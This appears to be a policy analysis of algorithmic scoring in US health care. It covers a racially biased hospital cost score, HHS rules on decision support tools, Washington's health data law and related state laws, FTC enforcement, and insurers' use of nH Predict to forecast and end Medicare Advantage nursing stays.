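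Even a perfect prediction of cost would produce the gap, because hospitals spend less on Black patients. The gap therefore doesn't depend on recovering information that the law forbids, as the lender did through the pharmacy flag. Adding race to the model would widen the gap, since the model could then predict the lower spending more accurately.

### What fixed the score

The company and the researchers tried combining the prediction of cost with a prediction of how many active chronic conditions a patient would have. By one measure, this reduced the bias by more than 80%.

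In the example, a score that still counts cost selects exactly the same patients as counting conditions alone. Dividing each patient's cost by $2,000 gives an equivalent number of conditions, which is then averaged with the real number. A white patient with four conditions gets (4 + 4) / 2 = 4, while a Black patient with five, whose cost converts to 3.75, gets (3.75 + 5) / 2, or about 4.4, and now ranks higher. A real hospital would have many more borderline cases, so some bias would remain.

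The company could argue that cost was a reasonable target. Spending data is available for every insured patient, and extra care is partly meant to prevent expensive hospital stays. A hospital that only wants to save money may prefer to give that care to patients who are likely to be expensive. But some high costs can't be avoided, and someone who has missed years of check-ups may have low bills now and an expensive emergency later. The right target also depends on what the hospital has promised, and a programme for patients with complex health needs should measure those needs.

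A hospital that had bought the old score would have had to replace it to use a better version, and no law gave the company or its customers a deadline for doing so.

### Why existing law would have missed it

HIPAA allowed the hospital to use its records this way because coordinating care for a population of patients counts as health care operations. HIPAA also gives patients access to their own records, and HHS, the federal health department, strengthened this right in a rule issued in November 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that providers must now plan for a 15-day deadline. But if the Black patient in the example had requested her records, she would have found them correct, because she did have five conditions and her care did cost $7,500.

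The credit laws would not have helped either. A place in a hospital's care programme isn't credit and probably isn't one of the other purposes the FCRA lists. Even if the FCRA had applied, patients would have had no error to dispute.

Under a duty to explain, the patient would have learned that her score was low because her past care had cost little, which is true but unhelpful. If she had also learned that the score predicted spending, she could have objected that spending isn't illness, but she wouldn't have known that hospitals spend more on other people who are equally ill. In practice, she would probably not have known that there was a score at all. Unlike a borrower who is turned down for a loan, a patient whom the hospital never invites into a programme usually doesn't know of any decision to ask about.

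A human review duty might have helped some patients. A doctor who knew a Black patient could have seen that she was sicker than her score suggested and recommended her for the programme. But the doctor would have seen only their own patients, and could easily have taken each case for an isolated mistake.

A rule against using race as an input would have changed nothing, since the score already left race out. The score would also have passed a test like the one Regulation B requires, which checks whether a score still predicts its target, because its target was cost and it predicted cost well.

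The researchers didn't need the formula to find the problem, because they had each patient's score, spending, medical records and race. A hospital is better placed than a lender to make this kind of check, because it usually continues to treat the patients it left out of a programme and can see how ill they are, while a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### The federal rule on patient care tools

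Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 HHS issued a regulation under it that includes a provision on "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210). eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as any tool, automated or not, that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions, so the term covers a paper flowchart as well as a machine-learning model.

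The regulation applies to organisations that receive HHS funding, to HHS itself, and to the insurance marketplaces created by the Act. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), it covers any provider or supplier that receives Medicare payments, which includes nearly every US hospital. Employers are exempt when they act as sponsors of staff health plans. A company that only sells tools has no duties under the provision, because HHS's civil rights office regulates how providers and insurers use tools and leaves the tools themselves to other agencies.

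The provision has three parts:

- Since 5 July 2024, covered organisations must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
- Since 1 May 2025, they must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- Since the same date, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they have identified.

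HHS explained what it meant by reasonable efforts in a letter of 10 January 2025, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. A hospital could read medical journals, ask vendors which inputs their tools rely on, and keep a register of the tools it uses. To reduce the risks, it could train staff, let them override a tool, or audit its results in practice. HHS would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. HHS would also consider whether warnings about a tool were publicly available, and whether the hospital had changed the tool or used it for something its developer hadn't intended.

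### Does the rule reach a cost score?

HHS seems to have had in mind tools like a score that picks patients for extra care. In the regulation's preamble, published in the Federal Register (2024), HHS wrote that the provision covers tools for allocating resources and managing groups of patients, and it cited the 2019 study in that passage. HHS also included tools that insurers use to decide whether treatment is necessary.

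But the definition covers only clinical decisions. Some commenters wanted the provision to include tools for billing, pricing and deciding who is eligible for benefits. HHS didn't go that far, though it asked for comments on whether it should. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* points out that many tools used in health care fall outside the definition. A hospital could argue that choosing people for a care programme is an administrative decision, although the preamble makes this difficult.

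The larger difficulty is that the two duties in force since May 2025 depend on a tool's inputs. The cost score used age and sex, but not race. If a hospital followed HHS's advice and asked the vendor whether the score uses race, the vendor could truthfully say no, and the hospital would have little reason to look further for racial bias. HHS also suggested testing whether a tool's output varies with its measurement of race, but changing a patient's recorded race from Black to white would not change this score. The score would pass every check of this kind, even though removing its bias would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

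Because the score used age and sex, a hospital would still have to identify it and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use. The regulation doesn't limit these efforts to the characteristics a tool measures, so a thorough audit might reveal the racial gap. But HHS wrote in its letter that the efforts may vary with the input in question, and a hospital that checked only for bias by age and sex could argue that it had done enough. DLA Piper similarly criticizes the regulation for not directly addressing implicit bias, which the firm considers the source of much of the bias in health care AI.

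HHS didn't look only at inputs. One example in its letter is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Race isn't an input, but some devices overestimate the oxygen levels of patients with darker skin, which can delay their care. HHS wrote that hospitals might have to reduce this risk, for instance by teaching staff to look for other signs of breathing trouble. By the same reasoning, a hospital that had read the 2019 study would have to address the racial gap in a cost score, even if it had already checked the score for bias by age and sex. The text of the regulation doesn't clearly require this, so HHS might lose such a case.

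That leaves the general ban, which applies to all decision support tools regardless of their inputs. What HHS did in 2026 makes it doubtful that the ban covers an unintended gap.

### Race in the kidney equation

The two newer duties are much better suited to a tool that adjusts its result for race. The best-known example is an equation that uses the blood level of a waste product, along with facts such as age and sex, to estimate how well the kidneys filter. A higher result, called the estimated glomerular filtration rate or eGFR, means healthier kidneys. For years, the usual equations gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same blood test result.

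Suppose the adjustment adds 16%, and patients can join the waiting list for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. A Black woman with an unadjusted result of 18 gets 20.9 and has to wait. She reaches 20 only when her unadjusted result has fallen to 17.2. If that result falls 2 points a year, she joins the list about 1.4 years later than a white woman with the same age and blood tests. HHS's letter cites research showing that the adjustment led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists.

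A hospital that asks which of its tools use race will find this equation immediately. It can then switch to an updated equation without race, as HHS suggested, or make sure the race adjustment doesn't deprive Black patients of services they would otherwise get.

The medical profession had already acted. In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation for estimating kidney function that doesn't use race. In 2023 the US transplant network told hospitals to identify Black patients whose place on the waiting list the old equation had delayed and to credit them with the lost time. Waiting time counts toward priority, so this moved existing patients up the list as well as changing how new test results were calculated.

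Lung specialists made a similar change. In 2023, a workshop panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided that doctors should no longer consider race when interpreting lung tests, because Black patients' lung disease was going undiagnosed, according to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*. Specialists could settle these questions without a court or a regulator because the equations, including the race adjustments, were public. The regulation can still help because it applies to hospitals that have kept an old equation in their software.

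Removing race helped in these cases because the equations used it in a way that made Black patients look healthier. The same fix was impossible for the cost score, which did not use race. A rule that covers only inputs is therefore likely to catch mistakes that doctors can already see and to miss ones like the cost score's.

### Still in force, but weaker

The provision on decision support tools, section 92.210, is still in force. On 22 October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published in June, lists the affected provisions. Section 92.210 isn't among them, and HHS confirmed that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

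A change to another civil rights rule matters more for the cost score. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers federally funded programmes. HHS's Title VI regulations used to prohibit methods with a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose. HHS removed these provisions in July 2026, effective immediately. Its civil rights office will still consider statistical gaps, but only alongside other facts, as evidence of intentional discrimination.

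LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes in *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) that the change is limited to Title VI. HHS didn't rewrite section 92.210, so that section's ban arguably still covers unintended effects. But HHS now holds that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and it would probably read Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination the same way. Claims about age or disability rest on other statutes and may survive.

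Proving intent would be hard in a case like this. The company chose cost because the data was convenient, and the hospital bought a score that didn't use race. A hospital that kept using the score after reading the study would be in a weaker position, but knowing about a harmful effect isn't the same as intending it.

Patients can't easily take over enforcement themselves. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in Alexander v. Sandoval that individuals can't sue under Title VI's regulations over unintended discriminatory effects. That left federal agencies to enforce this part of the regulations, and HHS has now stopped doing so.

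HHS argued that the old provisions encouraged hospitals and universities to balance their numbers by race to avoid trouble with regulators. This may be true of some decisions, but correcting the cost score did not require such balancing. The new score predicted illness as well as cost, and it could ignore race just as the old one had. The researchers needed data on race only to find the error. The 2024 regulation also still allows organisations to take their own nondiscriminatory steps to overcome conditions that have limited a group's participation, and changing what a score predicts should qualify.

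If HHS did find discrimination, it could require a hospital to help people who would otherwise have been in a programme, and it could begin proceedings to suspend federal funding. But it doesn't seem to have announced a case about a decision support tool. The main case it has publicized recently under Section 1557 is about medical school admissions. In September 2026 it announced that the admissions process at Duke University's medical school violated both Title VI and Section 1557 (HHS, 2026).

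### What a hospital can check

Without much pressure from regulators, the quality of the checks depends largely on the hospitals, which had no standard method to adopt when the regulation appeared. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, an analysis of models that predict which patients will return to hospital, noted that there were checklists for spotting possible bias but no agreed way to measure it routinely in models already in use.

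The 2019 comparison is a good first check for whether a score predicts the wrong thing. Without the vendor's help, a hospital can take patients with similar scores, count their chronic conditions, and see whether the average differs between groups. Most hospitals record patients' race, so they don't have to guess it from surnames and addresses as lenders do.

Small hospitals may have too few patients for this to work. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 patients and offers extra care to the 150 with the highest scores, 20 of whom are Black. Suppose also that those 20 have, on average, one more chronic condition than the other 130, and that the number of conditions typically varies by about two from patient to patient. The hospital would have only about a 55% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The vendor could pool data from all its customers, as it did after the 2019 study,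 and would almost certainly detect the same gap. But section 92.210 puts its duties on the hospital, and HHS's list of reasonable efforts advises the hospital to ask the vendor about the score's inputs, not its results.

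## Washington's health data law and the limits of HIPAA

The hospital that used the cost score had to follow HIPAA and federal civil rights rules. Many other organisations that hold health information have to follow neither. HIPAA's protection of a record depends on who holds it, regardless of what it reveals. In 2023 Washington State passed a law to cover much of the health data that HIPAA leaves out, including guesses that companies make about people's health from ordinary data.

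### From a clinic to a marketing score

Suppose a clinic in Spokane diagnoses a woman with diabetes, and a pharmacy fills her prescription. HIPAA protects both records. She then buys test strips and sugar-free sweets at a supermarket and scans her loyalty card. The supermarket sells the purchase record, with her name and address, to a data broker, which adds her to a list of households with diabetes. A marketing company buys the list and scores her 83 out of 100 for how likely she is to order medical supplies by mail. HIPAA does not cover the supermarket, the broker or the marketing company, although their records point to the same illness as the clinic's.

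*Beyond HIPAA*, a 2026 paper for EPIC by Geoghegan, Bernstein and colleagues, describes many sources of health data. Fitness watches record heart rates, and genetic testing companies hold their customers' DNA. Phone location data can also suggest a diagnosis, since someone whose phone is regularly at a dialysis centre probably has kidney disease. The news site The Markup found the Meta Pixel, a hidden piece of code that reports visitors' actions to Facebook, on the websites of a third of the top 100 US hospitals.

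Some companies turn data like this into scores. Target has used shopping records to estimate which customers are pregnant. The data broker LexisNexis advertises that it predicts people's medical costs from 442 non-medical attributes, including property and criminal records. Geoghegan and colleagues point out that someone in perfect health could get a bad score for living in an area with many sick people.

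The harm depends on who buys the data. An advert for cheaper test strips may be welcome, but the Justice Department has charged three brokers over the sale of lists of vulnerable people to scammers. The Affordable Care Act stops insurers from charging sick people more for individual and small-group health plans, but not for life, disability or long-term care policies.

### Data without names

HIPAA stops applying to records once a hospital or insurer has de-identified them. The organisation can either have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or delete 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, full dates and usually all but the first three digits of the ZIP code. It can then sell the data to researchers or data companies.

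The best-known failure of de-identification predates these rules. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched hospital records without names to voter rolls by birth date, ZIP code and sex, and found the records of the governor of Massachusetts. By a rough calculation, a five-digit ZIP area of 25,000 people has on average fewer than one woman with any given full birth date. In a three-digit ZIP area of 500,000 people, about nine women share a full birth date and about 3,100 share a birth year. Deleting birth dates and most of the ZIP code therefore makes such matching much harder, although a rare illness or an unusual series of treatments can still single someone out.

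De-identified data can feed scores even if nobody re-identifies a single patient. Suppose such records show that 12% of women in their sixties in the Spokane area have diabetes. An anonymous survey finds that 60% of people with diabetes regularly buy sugar-free sweets, compared with 10% of others. A company with a loyalty card file can now calculate how likely a named buyer of these sweets is to have diabetes:

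(0.12 × 0.60) / (0.12 × 0.60 + 0.88 × 0.10) = 0.072 / 0.160 = 45%

The estimate has risen from 12% to 45%, and this could happen even if the woman was never in the hospital data. De-identification protects the patients whose records trained the model but not the people the company later scores.

### What the Washington law requires

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) has applied to most companies since 31 March 2024 and to small businesses since 30 June 2024. It defines consumer health data as personal information that can be linked to someone and identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes information that a company has "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", for instance by an algorithm, and uses to associate a person with a health condition or treatment. The 45% estimate would probably count as consumer health data under this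 definition.

The Washington State Attorney General's *Protecting Washingtonians’ Personal Health Data and Privacy* explains that a record of buying toilet paper is ordinarily not health data, but that an app that tracks someone's digestion does collect health data. The sweet purchases in the loyalty file would therefore become health data only when a company used them to infer something about the buyer's health.

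A company may collect health data only with the person's consent or to the extent needed to provide something the person asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent for either. "Collect" includes "infer", so a broker that infers someone has diabetes needs that person's consent, even if it has never dealt with them.

The rules on selling are stricter. The customer must sign an authorization that names the buyer and the purpose, and it expires after a year. The seller may not make her purchase depend on signing. Applied to the woman in Spokane, the two laws give these results:

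| Holder | Record | HIPAA | Washington's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic and pharmacy | Diagnosis, prescription | Applies | Exempt |
| Supermarket | Test strips, name, address | Doesn't apply | Consent or necessity to collect; signed authorization to sell |
| Broker | Place on a diabetes list | Doesn't apply | Consent to collect; a new authorization to sell |
| Marketing company | Score based on the list | Doesn't apply | Consent to collect and infer |

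If the supermarket asks 10,000 customers for authorization and 5% sign, it can sell 500 records. If 5% of those people then sign the broker's request, the broker can sell 25 records to the marketing company. The authorization rule therefore almost bans long chains of sales.

But the supermarket could avoid a sale by hiring the marketing company as a contractor to score its customers. It would still need consent for the health inference, but not an authorization to sell. Transfers in a merger or bankruptcy don't count as sales either, if the buyer follows the same law. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, customers feared that their DNA data would go to the highest bidder. Washington's authorization rule would not have stopped such a transfer.

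Washington's health data law exempts data governed by the FCRA or the federal financial privacy law, data covered by the state insurance commissioner's privacy rules, and health records de-identified under HIPAA's standard. It therefore limits marketing scores but doesn't cover most of the data used in credit and insurance scores.

### The right to sue

Washington's law covers state residents and anyone whose health data a company collects in the state. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023), the broad definition of "collect" could extend the law well beyond the state's borders. The attorney general and private individuals can both enforce it through the state's Consumer Protection Act.

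Cassaundra Maxwell filed the first private suit under the act on 10 February 2025, according to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025). She accused Amazon of using code in other companies' apps to collect location data that could reveal visits to health services, and she also relied on federal wiretapping law. Amazon denied the claims, telling News From The States that its contracts forbid app publishers to send it such data and that it discards any it receives by accident. The law firm WilmerHale expected similar suits to depend on how the court ruled, in *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025). In January 2026, Geoghegan and colleagues could still report only allegations.

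The health data law treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice affecting the public interest. But under the Consumer Protection Act, a private plaintiff, unlike the attorney general, must also show that the violation injured her "business or property". An unwanted leaflet about test strips costs the woman in Spokane nothing. She would have a stronger claim if a score made her lose money, but the scores most likely to do that are credit and insurance scores.

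This may help explain why many suits over health tracking use older laws. California's wiretapping statute allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss. In June 2026 a federal judge let a claim under it proceed against a pharmacy company (Bloomberg Government, *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit*, 2026). Another California judge certified four classes of Facebook users who say Meta collected their health information from providers' websites (Law360, *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*). A federal judge has said he will approve a $59.5 million settlement over a menstrual tracking app that shared data with Google (Law360, *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*). Such suits make secret tracking expensive, but they concern how a company obtained data, not how it scored anyone.

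### Other states

Several states have taken similar steps, with important differences:

| | Main rule for health data | Sale | Can private people sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Consent or necessity | Signed authorization | Yes |
| Nevada | Consent or necessity | Written authorization | No |
| Connecticut | Consent | Consent | No |
| Maryland | Strict necessity | Banned | No |
| New York (vetoed) | Consent or necessity | Banned | No |

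Nevada and Connecticut count data as health data only if a company uses it to identify someone's health. A Nevada supermarket could store years of test strip purchases without triggering the law, as long as it drew no conclusions about customers' health from them. Washington's definition covers purchases that identify a person's health, whether or not anyone has used them that way.

New York's legislature passed a broader bill in January 2025, which the governor later vetoed. Companies would have had to wait at least 24 hours before asking a customer for consent (Bloomberg Government's *NY Democrats Push New Health Data Privacy Bill After Hochul Veto* (2026)). Only the attorney general could have enforced the bill, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation or 20% of a company's revenue from New York consumers, whichever was greater (Morrison Foerster's *New York’s NYHIPA Faces Veto Calls*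 (2025)). The bill would also have covered employees' data, financial institutions and health records de-identified under HIPAA (Ballard Spahr's *New York Governor Vetoes NY Health Privacy Act*). It would therefore have covered some data used for scoring that Washington's law does not.

Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed New York's health information privacy bill on 19 December 2025. In a memo quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act*, she objected that the bill's broad definitions created "potentially significant uncertainty" about which information it covered. In *Statement From Senator Liz Krueger And Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal On Governor's Veto*, the sponsors, Krueger and Rosenthal (2025), accused her of putting Big Tech's interests first. In February 2026 they filed a new version without language that business groups had long opposed.

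### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

At the federal level, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices by companies outside HIPAA. Its 2023 case against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, closely resembles the Spokane example. According to the FTC, GoodRx had promised not to share users' health information with advertisers, but listed people who had bought particular medicines, such as heart drugs, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to target them with adverts. The company agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. The case was the first under a 2009 rule that requires companies with personal health records to report unauthorized disclosures.

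The same year, the FTC accused the online counselling service BetterHelp of giving Facebook, Snapchat and others the email addresses of people seeking therapy, after promising to keep such information private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, which went towards refunds, and accepted a similar ban. In July 2026 the FTC, Utah and California sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, alleging that it sent health data to Meta and Snap. The company denies the allegation (Levine 2026, *Hims & Hers Sued Over Sharing Health Data With Meta, Snap*).

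These cases depended heavily on companies having broken their promises. A company that honestly describes its data sales in a privacy policy few people read is harder to accuse of deception, although the FTC can still argue that the practice is unfair. The orders also do little to restrict in-house analysis. Cerebral, a therapy platform that settled in 2024, may no longer use health data for targeted advertising but may still use it to measure how well its app and adverts work.

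### Replacing consent with limits

Geoghegan and colleagues consider the right to sue the best part of Washington's law. They see its reliance on consent as the main weakness, because people have to understand privacy policies and decide about each company. They want three substantive limits instead. Companies could collect and use health data only as strictly necessary to provide what the person asked for, as Maryland now requires. Nobody could sell health data, and data brokers could not use it or make inferences about anyone's health.

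They also propose that care providers and insurers not use consumer health data in AI systems that make significant health care decisions. This would keep shopping records out of treatment decisions, but it would probably not have changed the hospital's cost score, which used the hospital's own patient data. Maryland already lets people opt out of profiling for some fully automated decisions, including those on lending, jobs and health care, but not those on insurance.

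In the Spokane example, a strict necessity rule would let the supermarket record that the woman spent $40, so that it could give her loyalty points. It is less clear whether the rule would let it record what she bought. If the scheme offered coupons based on past purchases, the supermarket could argue that it needed the list of purchases to provide the service she had joined. A company can often widen what it may collect by widening the service, so regulators would have to decide which services people had really requested. The ban on sales would be easier to enforce because it doesn't depend on that judgement.

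### Cost, consent fatigue and research

Businesses mostly object to the breadth of these laws. Advertising groups and others warned Hochul that New York's bill would raise costs and disrupt everyday services, according to MediaPost's *NY Governor Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. Tech:NYC (2025), a technology industry group, said the affected services had little to do with what people think of as health care. In Washington, critics argued that small businesses would struggle to comply, and the legislature gave those businesses three extra months. Neither objection includes a cost estimate, but the complaint about breadth is partly justified. If almost any purchase can support a guess about health, a shop may not know which of its records the law covers until it starts to analyse them.

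Another problem is consent fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop considering them. The privacy researchers Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that the average American internet user would need more than 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. New York's 24-hour wait would have separated the request from signing up, but it would also have interrupted people a second time. Fatigue seems a stronger argument for limits like Maryland's than for weaker laws, because it suggests that a click is weak evidence of what people want.

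Medical researchers worry more specifically that people who refuse consent may differ from those who give it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients had a side effect from a drug, and 50% of those 1,000 let researchers use their data, compared with 80% of the others. The researchers would see 500 cases among 7,700 patients, or 6.5% instead of the true 10%. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, concluded in 2009 that HIPAA's privacy rule was impeding important research. Washington's law avoids much of this problem by exempting data de-identified under HIPAA and health data used in public-interest research overseen by an ethics board or similar body. The concern applied more strongly to New York's bill, which would have covered de-identified records.

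### The free-speech limit

Any ban on selling data must also comply with the First Amendment. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. Pharmacies sold these records to data companies, whose reports helped drug makers' sales representatives decide which doctors to visit and what to say. The law barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug makers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented.

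In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that Vermont's law on prescription records restricted speech because of its content and its speaker. Researchers and insurers could still use the records, including to persuade doctors to prescribe cheaper drugs, but drug makers could not use them to market brand-name ones. The majority rejected Vermont's argument that the law protected doctors' privacy, because it let so many others see the records. The majority added that a law allowing disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, as HIPAA does, would have presented a different case.

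A general rule on health data is therefore safer than one aimed at advertisers. Washington's authorization rule applies to sales for any purpose and protects patients' own information, which is more private than a doctor's prescribing habits. But a challenger could argue that the rule's exemptions for credit, finance and insurance let favoured industries use data that the state denies to marketers. EPIC's proposed ban on health inferences by data brokers would probably be harder to defend, because it singles out one kind of company and limits the conclusions it may draw. The states can cite a 2001 federal appeals court ruling that upheld the FCRA's restrictions on a credit bureau's sale of marketing lists, though Sorrell may have weakened that precedent.

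### Scores built from innocent data

A marketing company that wanted to avoid Washington's law could drop the diabetes list and train a model directly on who orders medical supplies. The inputs might be 300 ordinary facts about shopping, such as purchases of sweets, shoe sizes and the time of day people shop. The model would never calculate anyone's chance of having diabetes, but most people with high scores would have it.

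The company could argue that it identified likely customers, not patients. That argument looks weak for test strips, because predicting that someone will buy them comes close to saying she has diabetes. It gets stronger as the target moves away from health:

| What the score predicts from shopping data | Is it health data in Washington? |
|---|---|
| Whether she is pregnant | Yes |
| Next year's medical costs | Probably, as a prediction of future health |
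| Whether she will order medical supplies | Probably |
| Whether she will accept a higher price | Probably not, unless the company uses an inference about her health |
| Whether she will miss a loan payment | Probably not, and the FCRA exemption may apply anyway |

Illness could affect all five predictions through proxies, just as proxies let a lender recover part of an input it is forbidden to use. Nobody needs to associate the woman with a condition to make the last two predictions, so the consent rule may never apply to them. Someone who refuses consent to a diabetes score could still pay more because she shops like people with diabetes.

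Refusals also do little to stop a company from learning these patterns. If only 5% of 100,000 customers agree to share their health data, the company can still learn from 5,000 people which purchases go with which illnesses. It would need consent from the other 95,000 to use those patterns to label them as ill, but it might not need consent to use the patterns to choose inputs for a price score, so the score could still reflect their illnesses.

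### Whether the trade has changed

Most of the available measurements predate the state laws. Joanne Kim contacted 37 brokers for *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data* (2023), a Duke University study, and found 11 willing to sell her the kind of mental health data she asked for. In 2022 the news site Gizmodo found more than two dozen brokers promoting lists of people who were or might be pregnant. The Markup's count of hospital websites also dates from 2022.

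Later evidence shows that the trade continued. In January 2025, nine months after Washington's law took effect, EPIC complained to the FTC about the audience categories in Google's automated auctions for advertising space. One category was people likely to be taking prescription medicine for a heart condition. In April 2025 The Markup found that California's health insurance marketplace had been sending LinkedIn data about visitors, including whether they were pregnant. Neither finding shows what happened to Washington residents, who might have been dropped from the lists while everyone else stayed on them. A researcher could check by asking brokers every year for the same list in Washington and in neighbouring Idaho, which has no comparable law.

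These counts cover lists and trackers, not scores, and it is still unclear whether the law has changed any score. Washington residents could gather some of the evidence themselves, because they have a right to see the health data a company holds about them, including its inferences, and to get a list of the third parties that received it. But they need to know which company to ask, and the woman in Spokane has never heard of the company that gave her 83 points.

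## Medicare Advantage: predicted recovery times and denied care

Washington's legislature wrote its health data law for companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. HIPAA covers health insurers but lets them use patients' records to manage costs, and some use the records to predict how long a patient will need care. The best-known dispute over such predictions concerns Medicare Advantage, the part of US public health insurance for older people that private insurers run. It had more than 30 million members in 2023.

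The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a fixed amount per member, so they keep what they don't spend. Much of the money at stake is in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. The average stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of care at home, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Medicare Advantage must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers, but insurers may require approval in advance. In 2026, 95% of members are in plans that require it for skilled nursing stays, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

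### How a forecast becomes an end date

naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for several insurers, developed a tool called nH Predict. Optum, a sister company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported on the news site STAT in 2023 that the tool uses a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people in a database of six million patients. It then uses their records to forecast how many days of care the patient will need.

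Suppose the tool finds ten similar patients, who needed 8, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 24 and 30 days of care. A forecast of 16.6 days, their average, is exactly right for the group, but an insurer that stops paying for everyone after day 17 cuts off four of the ten, who together needed 24 more days.

The forecast doesn't stop payment by itself. A care coordinator follows the patient's progress, and a doctor working for the insurer or its contractor can decide that she no longer qualifies for coverage. The insurer then sends her a notice, normally at least two days before payment ends, and she has until noon on the day before the end date to ask an outside reviewer for a fast decision. If she loses the appeal and stays, she pays for the extra days herself. The forecast in effect sets the end date if the coordinator and the doctor start from it and look for reasons to keep to it.

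The Senate report describes one case that fits this pattern. A naviHealth document projected that a patient admitted to a nursing facility in June 2019 would need 16.6 days there, based on "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. A single case can't show how often this happened, and a doctor might have chosen the same day without the forecast.

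The target may also be flawed, as it was in the hospital score that predicted cost instead of illness. Records show how long patients stayed, which depends partly on when their insurers stopped paying. If the ten shortened stays in the example went into the database, the average for the next similar patient would be 14.2 days. naviHealth may correct for this, but outsiders have not been able to check.

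### What the press and the Senate found

In November 2023 Ross and Herman reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers at UnitedHealth's subsidiary had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. Employees would have struggled to meet that target without ending some stays early to offset longer ones. The Senate staff cited this reporting without confirming it, and noted that informal pressure on employees is unlikely to appear in official documents.

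Their own main contribution was data that regulators did not collect. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for care in facilities after hospital in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its denial rate for all requests barely moved, from 7.3% to 7.6%. The figures by type of facility look like this:

| Share of admission requests denied | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 12.6% |
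| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denials for skilled nursing rose from about 3,000 to about 34,000 a year, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for the insurer. But the data don't show that nH Predict caused the increase. The data cover only refusals to admit patients, while the main complaint about the tool is that it shortens stays. UnitedHealth has since sworn in court that naviHealth does not use the tool for the other two kinds of facility, where denial rates rose by more percentage points. Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing fell slightly over the same period, although it had also hired naviHealth, in 2017.

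Some internal documents are more suggestive. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 described a care coordinator using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in hospital. The company told the Senate subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the tool decided on admissions. In early 2021 a company committee learned that a different model, which sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases for human review, had sped up reviews and increased denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence that the first reviewers had missed. That is possible, but the committee had a financial reason to accept the explanation.

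### The case against UnitedHealth

The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota on 14 November 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care that members were entitled to, and that the tool is wrong more than 90% of the time. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Patients appealed only a few denials, so it is not an error rate for the tool.

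UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. An Optum spokesperson quoted in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said the tool is a guide that helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need. According to the spokesperson, the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

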